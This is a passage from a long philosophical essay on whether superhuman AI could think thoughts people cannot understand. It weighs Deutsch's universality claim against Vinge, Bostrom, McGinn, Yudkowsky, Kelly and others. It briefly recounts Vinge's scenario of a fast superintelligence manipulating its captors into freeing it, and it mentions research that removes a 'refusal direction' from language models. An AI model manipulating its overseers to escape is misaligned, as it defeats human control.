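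In the software part of the argument, Deutsch believes that people can now create any explanation by guessing and then criticising their guesses. He thinks human thought gained this ability in a sudden jump, as many other systems did when they became universal. Picture-writing, for example, may need a new sign for each new word, but an alphabet of a few dozen letters can spell words that nobody has invented yet. He argues that saying people could never understand something, even with more speed and memory, amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

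Inventing and understanding are more closely related in this theory than in Sullivan's. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, an interview from September 2025, Deutsch said that nobody can pour knowledge into another person. The listener has to guess what the speaker means, using the speaker's words and behaviour as clues. Understanding an explanation is therefore a creative act, and it uses the same ability as inventing one.

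A blog post in Scientific American, *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, called Deutsch's hope that science will keep making the world more comprehensible "delusional thinking". A sympathetic essay, *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, in effect replies that his optimism is a claim that people can solve their problems, not a prediction that things will go well. The reply is fair, but it also means that even centuries without progress wouldn't refute him.

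### What Deutsch has said about current AI

Deutsch thinks all computers are equivalent, but he called large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, "almost the opposite" of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a program that can do every kind of thinking people can. He does find LLMs useful, and told Sana that he perhaps writes twice as fast with them. As hardware, he said, the brain, the chess engine and the LLM are all the same. They differ in their programs, and an AGI is the one kind of program that we don't yet understand even in principle.

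Deutsch expects an AGI to be a person, with a person's rights, and no more able to understand the world than we are. If it thinks faster because it has a faster computer, people can have one too. His interviewer asked whether a billion copies of him would be a massive advantage for humanity. He answered that two might be, but exact copies would compete for the same jobs, and people are valuable because they differ.

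The point about faster computers holds only if people can connect the computers to their own thinking. A person with a fast laptop gets quick answers to the questions they type, but still reads and thinks at the usual speed. Faster hardware would speed up an AGI's own thinking.

In the same interview, Deutsch said that the sign of an approaching AGI would be a theory explaining what general intelligence is, rather than anything found in the machine. He seemed to accept a different kind of evidence when he spoke with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had reached the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist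 David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He thinks we recognise general intelligence by a mind's own history, above all by how it chooses what to care about.

The Navier-Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 may show that a program can solve a famous problem, but it would not by itself pass this test, because mathematicians had long since decided that the problem was worth solving.

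### From running a program to understanding it

*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* presents universal explainers as a consequence of the Church-Turing thesis, but the thesis isn't enough, because a universal explainer also needs the right program. Deutsch himself says that a chess engine runs on the same kind of universal hardware as a brain, yet a chess engine explains nothing. No theorem shows that the program people run can produce every explanation.

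The first half of the argument rests on a theorem and on the premise that a universal machine can simulate physical minds. The second half is a conjecture. In the book, Deutsch calls it his "guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He considers it conceivable that there are other levels of universality in between, and assumes only tentatively that there are not.

The conjecture may also be true only by definition. A universal explainer can create and understand any explanation "that can be understood at all". If that means "understood by people", then people automatically qualify, and we learn nothing about superintelligence. If it means "understood by any possible mind", the claim is substantial and needs support.

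The appeal to the supernatural doesn't show that people can understand anything a stronger mind can. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, and something could be beyond people in the same way but still have a good explanation that a stronger mind knows. Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees don't explain anything, so they aren't an example of an explainer that has reached its limit. That is a good answer to Rees's analogy, but it leaves only one kind of explainer to study, and we can't tell from one example whether a better kind is possible, though philosophers who believe in cognitive closure think it is.

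The problem with the argument about extra hardware is that it proves too much. Deutsch told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could in principle give it a fully human intellect. If being able to understand something after suitable alterations counts as being able to understand it, then apes can understand quantum theory too, and this standard no longer separates people from animals. A review of the book on the website Fourmilab even lists our own "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools that people might build to explain everything, but parents don't understand a subject just because their children do.

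Deutsch's position requires that people can learn every idea without anyone rewriting their brains. The best argument for this combines his view with Hanson's. A mind can put any explanation into words and define those words. Language lets people name a complicated thing and then use the name as if it were simple, so each definition can build on earlier ones. A reader can take as many steps as necessary and use paper to keep track of what they would otherwise forget. Mathematicians have taught each other some extremely strange ideas this way.

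It's less clear that following every step always adds up to understanding the whole. A bright five-year-old can learn the "and", "or" and "not" operations that computers are built from, but would understand a program no better than a clerk who follows it by rote. Closing that gap takes fifteen years of education, in which the child gradually learns thousands of other ideas. Understanding a superintelligence's ideas might take a thousand years of education. Sullivan and Deutsch would count that as a limit of time and memory, and perhaps it is, but nobody yet knows whether the education would work.

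### Objections from what people fail to understand

Patel raised a more practical objection. He said that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If these people can't understand quantum computing, it seems that not everyone is a universal explainer.

Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage, but 24% of the population is far too many for that to be the cause. He argued that for most of them the obstacle must be software, meaning the ideas, habits and interests they already have. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, and relatives of his own who had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

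Patel wasn't satisfied and asked why the same people would also choose lower-paid work, and why identical twins who grow up in different families have such similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait that the twins share. This is possible, but Patel's argument was stronger because he cited a measured pattern, and nobody has identified the trait Deutsch proposed.

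Deutsch could instead have accepted that people inherit differences in mental speed and memory, since his theory allows for both. But he would then have had to admit how much those differences can matter. If they can separate a person who struggles with a deposit slip from one who founded quantum computing, it isn't very reassuring to hear that a superintelligence would differ from us "only" in speed and memory.

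The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly* describes a similar dispute between two leading AI researchers in December 2025. LeCun said that human intelligence only seems general. He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Demis Hassabis answered that brains and today's large AI models are "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

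*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, February 2026) responds that it's far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete (able to compute whatever a Turing machine can). Even if they are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

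The counting argument is correct but doesn't favour a superintelligence. There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for assigning a yes or no to each set of answers, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules are random tables with no significant pattern. A person can look up an answer in such a table, and a stronger mind can do nothing more insightful because there is nothing more to understand. Chess is also a weak example, since Sullivan conceded from the start that stronger minds would find things we couldn't.

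The remark about blind spots is a bigger problem for the universality position. Nobody can give an example of an idea that no human can think of, so the lack of examples is poor evidence that no such ideas exist.

*The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025) objects that intelligence is a continuum, running from chess engines through people to an ideal universal explainer, and that no finite system could reach that ideal. The point about finite systems doesn't contradict Deutsch, who told Patel that by "any" program he means any program within our limits of speed and memory. The continuum does, because he believes that a creature either can create explanations or can't.

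Patel tested that belief with the example of a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, without seeing any other animal do it. To him this looked like guessing and testing, a limited form of creativity. Deutsch thought the cat's genes contained a sophisticated program that could cope with new surroundings but would lead another cat to do the same thing in the same circumstances. He said no animal can tell a story about what it did. If Deutsch is wrong about the cat, creativity can exist in limited amounts, and people may have only a limited amount.

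## Whether more powerful minds would have new kinds of thought

Sullivan and Deutsch believe people have crossed the last important threshold in thinking. If there is another threshold above us, a stronger mind could have thoughts that a person could never have, even with unlimited time, paper and explanation. Most arguments for a higher threshold start from animals, which can't follow our thoughts and don't seem to notice that they are missing anything.

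### Vinge's fast dog

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, came to the question while explaining why people couldn't safely lock up a superintelligence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine being locked in at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge thought that within a few of those years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity".

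"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to say precisely what it would be like, so he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. He evidently thought it would not, but added that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

The argument depends on three premises: that running a dog's mind faster doesn't make it human, that the dog lacks the right mental organisation, and that some possible organisation is as far above ours as ours is above the dog's. Sullivan accepted the first two, and three years later he used nearly the same dog example to argue for the opposite conclusion. So the example can't settle the dispute, which is entirely about the third premise.

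Vinge became less sure that superhuman minds would be unknowable. When several writers commented on his essay in 1998, he admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view that people could understand higher minds in at least a general way. He still had the intuition that they would be unknowable, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. He described a creature much like a person but with extraordinarily good intuition. Countless lower-level processes would correlate vast amounts of information and pass the results up to a conscious level that might not be much deeper than ours. This resembles Yudkowsky's combination of Kasparov and Deep Blue. It's not obvious that such a creature would have any new kinds of conscious thought, since it might just have much better hunches.

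### Bostrom's quality superintelligence

According to the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a page introducing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, people owe their dominant position to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people can't manage in practice, and it need not be faster or better at the things people can do. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo define this third form slightly differently, as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", though the word "qualitatively"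 leaves the definition vague.

Bostrom supports the idea with two comparisons. Other animals lack complex language, and giving a chimpanzee more time wouldn't enable it to write a book. Some people also lack one particular mental ability while being as clever as anyone else in other ways. In both cases the problem seems to be missing mental machinery rather than too little overall processing power. We evolved the machinery that helped our ancestors, and we have no reason to think that we evolved every useful kind. A machine might therefore have talents that no person has ever had, even if it had no more computing power than a brain.

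The two comparisons support different conclusions. Someone who can't recognise faces can still identify friends by their voices, measure the distance between people's eyes in photographs, and understand what other people do when they recognise a face. They have the concept of recognising a face, but lack an ability that would save them trouble. If a superintelligence's extra talents were like that, Sullivan could accept all of them. Only the comparison with animals suggests that people might be unable to understand what they lacked.

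People also differ from other animals in that they learn from an enormous stock of culture, and perhaps most of our advantage comes from that stock rather than from better brains. Bostrom answers that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of any other animal. This is good evidence that brains matter, as is the fact that no chimpanzee raised among people has learned algebra. It doesn't show how many further improvements of the same kind are possible.

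Bostrom accepts that people could solve any computable problem by working through a Turing machine's steps by hand, very slowly. A quality superintelligence would still differ from a speed superintelligence, which does human thinking faster, because a person who simulates a better mind by hand isn't thinking about the problem at all. Bostrom distinguishes what a form of superintelligence can do directly from what it can do indirectly by first creating another form. He thinks all three forms could indirectly do the same things, because each could eventually lead to the others. By that reasoning, people could also indirectly do whatever a quality superintelligence can by building one, though they might not understand what it told them.

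### McGinn, Chomsky and Dennett on cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued that consciousness is beyond human understanding. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he said that a mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. As The Transmitter summarises his view, our perceptual capacity limits which concepts we can form, and this closes us to the ones needed to understand consciousness.

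McGinn's argument has four main premises:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. Looking inward shows us our experiences, but doesn't show us that property.
3. Observing the brain shows us an object in space, and no feature of such an object reveals why it is conscious.
4. Inference can't fill the gap, because when we explain what we observe in matter, we use concepts of the same general sort as those we observe with.

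If all four premises are true, we can't form the concept we need. But the property itself would be natural, and another mind might find it simple. This directly answers Deutsch's complaint that calling something incomprehensible appeals to the supernatural. The fourth premise is the weakest. Physicists have inferred curved space-time and quantum states from instrument readings, and neither is much like anything anyone has seen or touched. McGinn would have to explain why inference can give us those concepts but not the one we need to explain consciousness.

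The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar position from biology. In the 1970s he began to divide our unanswered questions into "problems", which our minds can make progress on, and "mysteries", which they can't. He argued that a mind able to learn some things very easily must have a lot of built-in structure, and that the same structure will make other things hard or impossible to learn. Children pick up grammar from scattered examples without being taught rules. Rats are good at learning mazes, but no rat will solve a maze that requires turning at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky thought it would be very surprising if people, who are animals too, had no such limits.

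The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to both men in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that a monkey isn't baffled by questions about electrons, because it can't understand the questions, let alone the answers. People understand questions about consciousness well enough to be baffled by them. Dennett asked for a clear case of any creature that understands a question but couldn't understand the true answer if told it. Without one, he said, there was no evidence of cognitive closure in people.

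Dennett also used Chomsky's own work against him. Chomsky had shown that a speaker of English can understand an unlimited number of sentences. If consciousness has an explanation, Dennett argued, then some book of ordinary length presumably explains it as well as English can, and we could read every sentence of it. He asked which of those sentences we would be unable to understand.

McGinn could answer that the book would need a word for the missing concept, and that no definition in familiar words would convey it. We might then read each sentence without understanding the book, like the clerk who follows every step of a program without knowing what it is about. This is only a possibility, and Dennett was right to ask for an example. But his reply has a weakness, because a mind that can't understand the questions would never notice its own limits.

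*The end of science* makes McGinn's claim easier to assess by distinguishing representational access, the ability to develop accurate scientific representations of reality, from imaginative understanding, an immediate and intuitive grasp of those representations. In quantum mechanics, physicists have representational access without much imaginative understanding. Their equations predict experiments with great accuracy, but many of them still say that the theory makes no intuitive sense.

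A mind with what Yudkowsky calls a Perceptual Transcend would imaginatively understand everything people already represent. It might find quantum mechanics as obvious as we find a falling cup. McGinn's idea of cognitive closure is different, because he thinks we can't form the concept needed to explain how the brain produces consciousness. So a superintelligence that found all our theories obvious would not by itself be evidence for cognitive closure.

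### Wolpert's question about what nobody can imagine

In *A sliver of reality*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) asks about ideas so far beyond us that we haven't even thought of the questions. He describes his dog, which can fetch a ball but presumably can't imagine that the can its food comes in is made from processed rock. It surely can't imagine that the white lines slowly lengthening in the sky come from machines that are made from similar rock and look small only because they are so high up. Wolpert asks whether the dog could have any way of knowing that these ideas exist, and then wonders which ideas are beyond him in the same way.

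*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) gives Wolpert's fuller argument, which doesn't depend only on the dog. He considers language an aid to thought, perhaps the most important one people have developed, but calls it "horribly limited". All our science and mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Wolpert asks whether it is just a lucky coincidence that all of reality can fit into the one format our species happens to use. If it would take luck, we should suspect that some of reality doesn't fit.

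A defender of universality can reply that the dog has no language, and that language is what lets people keep introducing new ideas. This suggests that we are in a better position than the dog, but it doesn't answer Wolpert's question, which is about the limits of language itself. A creature that could think only in finite strings would find that everything it could think of was expressible in finite strings.

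Wolpert's argument gives a good reason to suspect that human thought is limited, but a much weaker reason to think that a superintelligence would escape the limit. A digital computer, too, works with finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. If that format leaves out part of reality, a superintelligence running on ordinary computers would miss the same part. To avoid this, it would need something like the imaginary devices that can compute more than Turing machines.

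### Max More and the possible bottleneck

Even if higher kinds of thought are possible, it doesn't follow that anyone would reach them. Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the organisation behind the Extropians list, made this objection in 1998. He had no doubt that AI would reach human level and expected somebody to speed it up after that, but he doubted that drastically smarter minds would follow quickly or easily. People had long had human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists hadn't used theirs to make anyone fundamentally smarter, and a machine at the same level would face the same problem. More wrote that a faster thinker would still have limited imagination and a limited ability to handle long chains of reasoning, and would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

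In the same discussion, the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko wrote that if we could already model the mind of a small insect, having a million times as much memory and processing speed in forty years would only give us "a lot of very fast insects". He argued that further progress would require better designs, which would have to come from slow human designers or some automatic form of evolution.

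Chislenko is right about speed alone, because running the same program faster doesn't change the program. But he makes an important exception. A million times more computing power could also run a search for better programs, which is how evolution eventually got from insects to people. Vinge made the same exception when he mentioned rewiring the dog. Vinge, More and Chislenko agree that speed is not enough, but they differ on how hard it would be to find a better design.

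Yudkowsky called More's objection the best anyone had raised, and answered it at length. He described an AI that improves itself as a loop in which greater intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient, and more efficient code makes it more intelligent. Whether this continues depends on the size of each gain compared with the one before. If the first round makes the AI 10% more capable and each later round yields half as much as the previous one, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total never gets much beyond 20%. Yudkowsky called a point where the gains dwindle a "bottleneck". If each round yields at least as much as the last, the process continues.

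He then conceded that the bottleneck might be at the human level. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence but could also be a sign of a universal bottleneck. He wrote that the human level would be a reasonable guess for where AIs would get stuck. He also admitted that More's hypothesis sounded "almost inevitable" in light of Algernon's Law, his own claim that evolution had left no easy way to make people much smarter.

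His main answer was that people don't design their own brains. Genes direct the brain's growth by methods nothing like human reasoning. If brains stopped improving, those methods may have run out of good options, but that wouldn't show that a designer with human-level intelligence would get stuck at the same point. Brains also use a lot of energy, about a fifth of the body's supply by his estimate, so larger ones might not have been worth the extra food. Machines don't have to find their own food, so they don't face that constraint.

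Yudkowsky also argued that a human-level AI would already have advantages over people, because it would combine human reasoning with a computer's speed and could read its own code. He expected the bottleneck to come before the human level, when an AI needs to understand its own architecture. Until it does, it can only make its existing abilities more efficient, not design new ones. He cited EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, which could improve its own rules but couldn't program new domains for itself. Yudkowsky said it was only a guess that this was the last bottleneck, and allowed that an AI with too little computing power might stay at the human level for years, though no more than ten.

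This is a good reply to More, because it explains why human intelligence could have levelled off without being near any general limit. It gives much less direct support to the idea of new kinds of thought. A newly designed ability might be a sense for computer code, which would make programming easy without letting the AI think anything a patient programmer couldn't. More could also ask why anyone should expect a mind at our level to understand its own architecture when people don't understand theirs. Being able to read its own code helps, but people can observe neurons and still don't understand how their own minds work.

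### Kelly and Pinker on the ladder of intelligence

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that the whole debate wrongly assumes minds can be ranked on a single scale, with insects near the bottom, people higher up and superintelligence at the top. He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Squirrels can remember where they hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but they do very badly at most other things. Kelly believes that intelligence has many dimensions and that improving one usually means sacrificing another, so he considers "smarter than humans" meaningless.

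Kelly, who is often counted among the sceptics about superintelligence, expects engineers to build machines with kinds of thought that do not exist in nature. He compares these machines to aeroplanes, which fly with propellers and fixed wings, a method no animal uses. He also imagines a quantum computer whose logic people couldn't understand. But he doesn't think these ways of thinking would be higher than ours. His position therefore differs from both Sullivan's and Vinge's.

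Kelly also rejects the usual argument from Turing-equivalence. He says no real system can ignore limits on time and memory, so minds made of very different materials will think differently in practice. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he calls the equivalence "practically irrelevant", but he and Kelly draw opposite conclusions about superhuman AI. Kelly goes too far when he adds that only something very like brain tissue could think in a very human way, because a difference in running time doesn't prove that one material is too slow to do what another does.

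Yudkowsky's reply to Forste also answers the objection that intelligence has many dimensions and so isn't a single ladder. A mind that was better than us at everything would be smarter than us however many dimensions there were. Kelly denies that any single machine will be better at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another. But that trade-off applies only when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain that has to fit in a skull. Engineers can add more computers to a data centre when a system needs another ability.

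Kelly then argues that intelligence is probably finite, since every physical quantity seems to be, and asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum. Intelligence may well be finite, but the maximum could still be far above the human level. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about ten million times the speed of a cheetah. His question also fits badly with his claim that human intelligence occupies one corner of a huge space of possible minds, since it would be odd if that corner contained the best of everything.

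The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar objection in 2022 in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange published on Aaronson's blog. Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real about people, since those who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others. But he compares this general factor to a magazine's overall rating of cars, which gives a buyer some information about each car but doesn't explain how engines work. In his view, extending the scale upwards wouldn't describe a new machine. He adds that simple programs could already beat people at many IQ test tasks in the 1970s, but couldn't cure cancer.

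Pinker compares "superintelligence" to "superpower". We can list Superman's powers and would recognise him if we saw him, but no single physical property called "superpower" produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength. We will have machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, each based on its own technology.

Aaronson agreed that he couldn't give an exact definition of superintelligence, but said he would recognise it in a being that surpassed John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the last century, by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. He saw no reason why human brains should be anywhere near the physical limit, since they had to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, and evolution didn't design them for algebraic number theory. A general-purpose computer can play music, store books, send messages and do difficult sums, but he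 also imagined a 19th-century sceptic who refused to believe that one device would do all of these, arguing that they had nothing in common.

The computer is a good answer to Pinker because it shows that one mechanism can underlie a very mixed list of abilities. However, Aaronson's test is about how much insight a mind has. An average person couldn't have done von Neumann's work, but can learn a fair amount of it from a textbook. If a superintelligence were as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond the average person, he could presumably have learned a fair amount from it too, and Sullivan would have been right about comprehension.

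### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, by Crivello, reproduces his summary. Chollet holds that intelligence is "situational", and that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He thinks that our environment currently limits our intelligence more than our brains do, and that most of our intelligence is in our civilisation. A better brain in the same surroundings might therefore achieve little more than we do. In the interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet repeated that people who expect an explosion rely on an implicit definition of intelligence.

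Chollet also argued, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that a single human brain can't design an intelligence greater than its own, because none of the billions of people who have lived has done so. But no single person had built an aeroplane by 1900 either. The evidence shows that the task is hard for one person with the knowledge available so far. Since Chollet says that civilisation does most of our thinking, the relevant designer would be a whole research community, or a large number of AIs with access to its work.

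One of Francois Chollet's arguments used the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that every problem-solving method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky replied that our world is highly regular and presents us with only some of those problems. A mind that is good at finding regularities can therefore do well at a wide range of tasks, including many its ancestors never met. For example, humans evolved on the savanna but have driven a car on the Moon.

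Chollet's later position is narrower than the title of his essay suggests. According to Mindscape, a podcast that interviewed him, he thinks large language models will never be truly intelligent, but that other approaches to AI might get there. So he no longer believes that machines can't match us, if he ever did. His emphasis on surroundings is also compatible with new kinds of thought. If culture gave people thoughts that no isolated brain would have had, a society of machines with its own culture might develop others.

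### What would count as a new kind of thought

People in this debate use "new kind of thought" for several different things, some of which are easy to find. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier research on coherent scientific ideas that existing research communities would be unlikely to come up with. An AI could well produce such ideas, but people could understand them once somebody wrote them down, so they would be new only in the sense that Sullivan conceded in 1996.

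A stronger candidate for a new kind of thought is a new semantic primitive, which Sullivan discussed in 1998. People may find the number line obvious because the brain has neurons that effectively form one, and he suspected that dogs have one too. Dogs can't reason beyond the numbers built into their brains, but people have invented infinite numbers, which aren't built into anyone's brain. A mind with an instinctive grasp of infinite numbers would find our theorems obvious, but Sullivan thought this would be "rather philosophically unprofound". By his standard, making a difficult thought easy doesn't make it a new kind of thought.

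Having new experiences is different from having new kinds of thought. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we can't know what it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by sonar. A machine with unfamiliar senses might have experiences that we could never share, if machines have experiences at all. But we can understand what an experience is for without sharing it. People who don't know what sonar feels like have built it and explained how bats use it.

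Bostrom's definition, tasks that people can't do in practice, is testable but too broad. A search engine meets it by storing billions of web pages, but few people would call that a new kind of thought. Long arguments also meet it. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) gives the example of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Anyone can understand the statement, but its proof depends on so many cases that people can't understand it. Each case is of a familiar kind, so the obstacle is the proof's length.

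Refuting Sullivan would require a concept that a stronger mind uses and that no person could learn, however long they studied. Nobody can ever confirm that a concept meets this description, because people who fail to learn it in a year might have succeeded in ten. But if even one person learned it, that would show that the concept didn't qualify. So the universality side can keep refuting particular examples, and the other side can always say that the real ones are still to come.

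Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a language model may use internal distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and they call these "xeno-representations". To study them, they separate locating a distinction inside a model from saying what it means. Researchers could find a pattern of activity, measure when it appears, strengthen or suppress it, and record how the model's behaviour changes, without knowing what the pattern represents.

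Researchers have already done this with familiar concepts. They found a direction in language models' internal activity that corresponds to refusing a request. Removing it made the models refuse much less often, and adding it made them refuse more. But the researchers already knew what refusal was. Most current methods require a human to label the concept, so they mainly find concepts people already have. The lack of known alien concepts in language models is therefore poor evidence that there aren't any.

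Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that such concepts could exist. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so we could put them all in a numbered list. If a model had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be more ways to divide those states into two groups than any numbered list could hold, so some divisions would have no description. This is true but of limited use, because real models have finitely many states and nearly all the possible divisions are as patternless as the random tables in Goldfeder and colleagues' counting argument. The same reasoning applies to human brains. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions that people can't describe.

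An unexplained pattern wouldn't settle the matter either. It might be a mixture of ordinary concepts, or a simple concept that nobody has thought of yet. English speakers easily learn the distinction Russian requires between lighter and darker blue, even though English has one general word for both. A fairer test would be to show people many examples, tell them each time whether the pattern was active, and see whether they learn to predict it. If they did, they would have acquired at least part of the concept. If they didn't, the pattern would remain a candidate for a new kind of thought.

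There may be no sharp boundary between human thought and new kinds of thought. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) asks whether we can define an ideal human mathematics, meaning everything that would eventually belong to it, and suggests treating this as a matter of degree. Drawing a sharp line runs into the same problem as an old joke about uninteresting numbers. If some whole numbers were uninteresting, the smallest of them would be interesting for that reason. Similarly, if someone identified the first idea beyond human mathematics, mathematicians would immediately start working on it, and it would become part of human mathematics.

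## Whether a difference in speed and cost amounts to a difference in ability

Sullivan and Deutsch allow that a superintelligence could be ahead of people in speed and memory. How much this concedes depends on how large the lead is. We can estimate it with an imaginary clerk who follows a program with pencil and paper, performs one arithmetical operation a second and never sleeps. Nobody multiplies long numbers that fast, so the estimates below overstate the clerk's speed.

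### Simulating a mind by hand

A language model is the easiest case because its program is known exactly. The French company Mistral previewed its model Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and released it for download on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only a small fraction of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Gerke's *Large 4* puts these active parameters at about 49 billion, while news.at's *Mistral Large 4* gives 52 billion, from the documentation accompanying the release. As a rule of thumb, each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 10¹¹ operations. The clerk would need roughly 3,300 years for one token, or 3,100 with the lower figure.

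For brains, the number of operations is much less certain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the number. He wrote in a summary, *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough. One method, which adds up what the brain's cells do when they signal and learn, gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

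| What the clerk simulates | Operations | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| One token from Mistral Large 4 | 10¹¹ | 3,300 years |
| A 50-token question and a 100-token answer | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 500,000 years |
| A minute of thought, low estimate | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 19 million years |
| A minute of thought, middle estimate | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 billion years |
| A minute of thought, high estimate | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 190 billion years |

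By the middle estimate, simulating one minute of an ordinary person would take billions of years, about as long as Yudkowsky allowed for simulating the greater mind's concepts. Simulating a minute of a mind a thousand times larger would take nearly two trillion years, so his figure was probably too low.

But the same arithmetic weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose the clerk's sister spends a minute deciding what to cook. Simulating that minute would take 1.9 billion years, but the clerk could find out what her sister decided, and why, by asking. So the time it takes to simulate a thought is a very poor guide to the time it takes to understand it. The billions of years matter only if simulating a superintelligence is the quickest way to understand it, and Yudkowsky didn't argue that it is.

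The figures are also for a single clerk. Eight billion people sharing the work perfectly would finish a token in 13 seconds and a minute of thought in about three months. In practice they would take longer, because many steps need the results of earlier ones.

### Where the gap comes from

One universal machine can usually imitate another without much slowdown, so simulation itself doesn't explain these enormous times. Software that runs old console games on a modern computer replaces each of the console's instructions with a short list of its own, so the slowdown factor stays the same however long the game runs. The cubic growth mentioned earlier is a worst case. When a Turing machine with several tapes imitates another Turing machine, T steps become about T × log T, multiplied by a constant that depends on the machines. For 10¹⁵ steps, the logarithm is about 50.

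Most of the gap comes from the clerk, who performs one operation a second while her brain, by Carlsmith's middle estimate, does the equivalent of 10¹⁵. All that activity goes into reading digits, remembering the multiplication table and moving a pencil. Her brain is powerful enough to run a human mind, since it is running one, but she can't load a different mind into it. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raises the objection to Deutsch that people can't wipe and reload their brains, so some built-in structure may always constrain them.

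A person following rules is a very slow machine running on a very fast one, the brain. Turing's mathematics shows that the slow machine is universal if it has enough paper. Deutsch's argument requires that the brain can think any thought, which the mathematics doesn't show.

People are also limited by memory. Copying out Mistral Large 4's trillion parameters at one a second would take about 32,000 years and fill two million thousand-page books, at 500 numbers a page. The same forum discussion includes the argument that people, unlike a truly universal machine, have finite memory, so there is a ceiling on the theories they can entertain. On this view, the ceiling is effectively a qualitative limit, because a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. This is plausible for a theory that someone has to hold in mind all at once, but less so for one that people can divide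 into chapters, because paper greatly extends what they can store, though not what they can consider at one moment.

*Are Human Brains Universal* defends a position between Sullivan's and Yudkowsky's. It argues that superintelligences would only do things that people can already do in principle, including useful things that people could never finish in the expected lifetime of the universe. The post compares a processor's five billion cycles a second with a person's 0.1 to 2. At those rates, an hour of the machine's time would equal at least 285,000 years of ours. That overstates the difference, since one processor cycle accomplishes much less than one human thought. Still, in ordinary speech, nobody would say that a person can solve a problem if it would take them 285,000 years.

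### Levin's universal search

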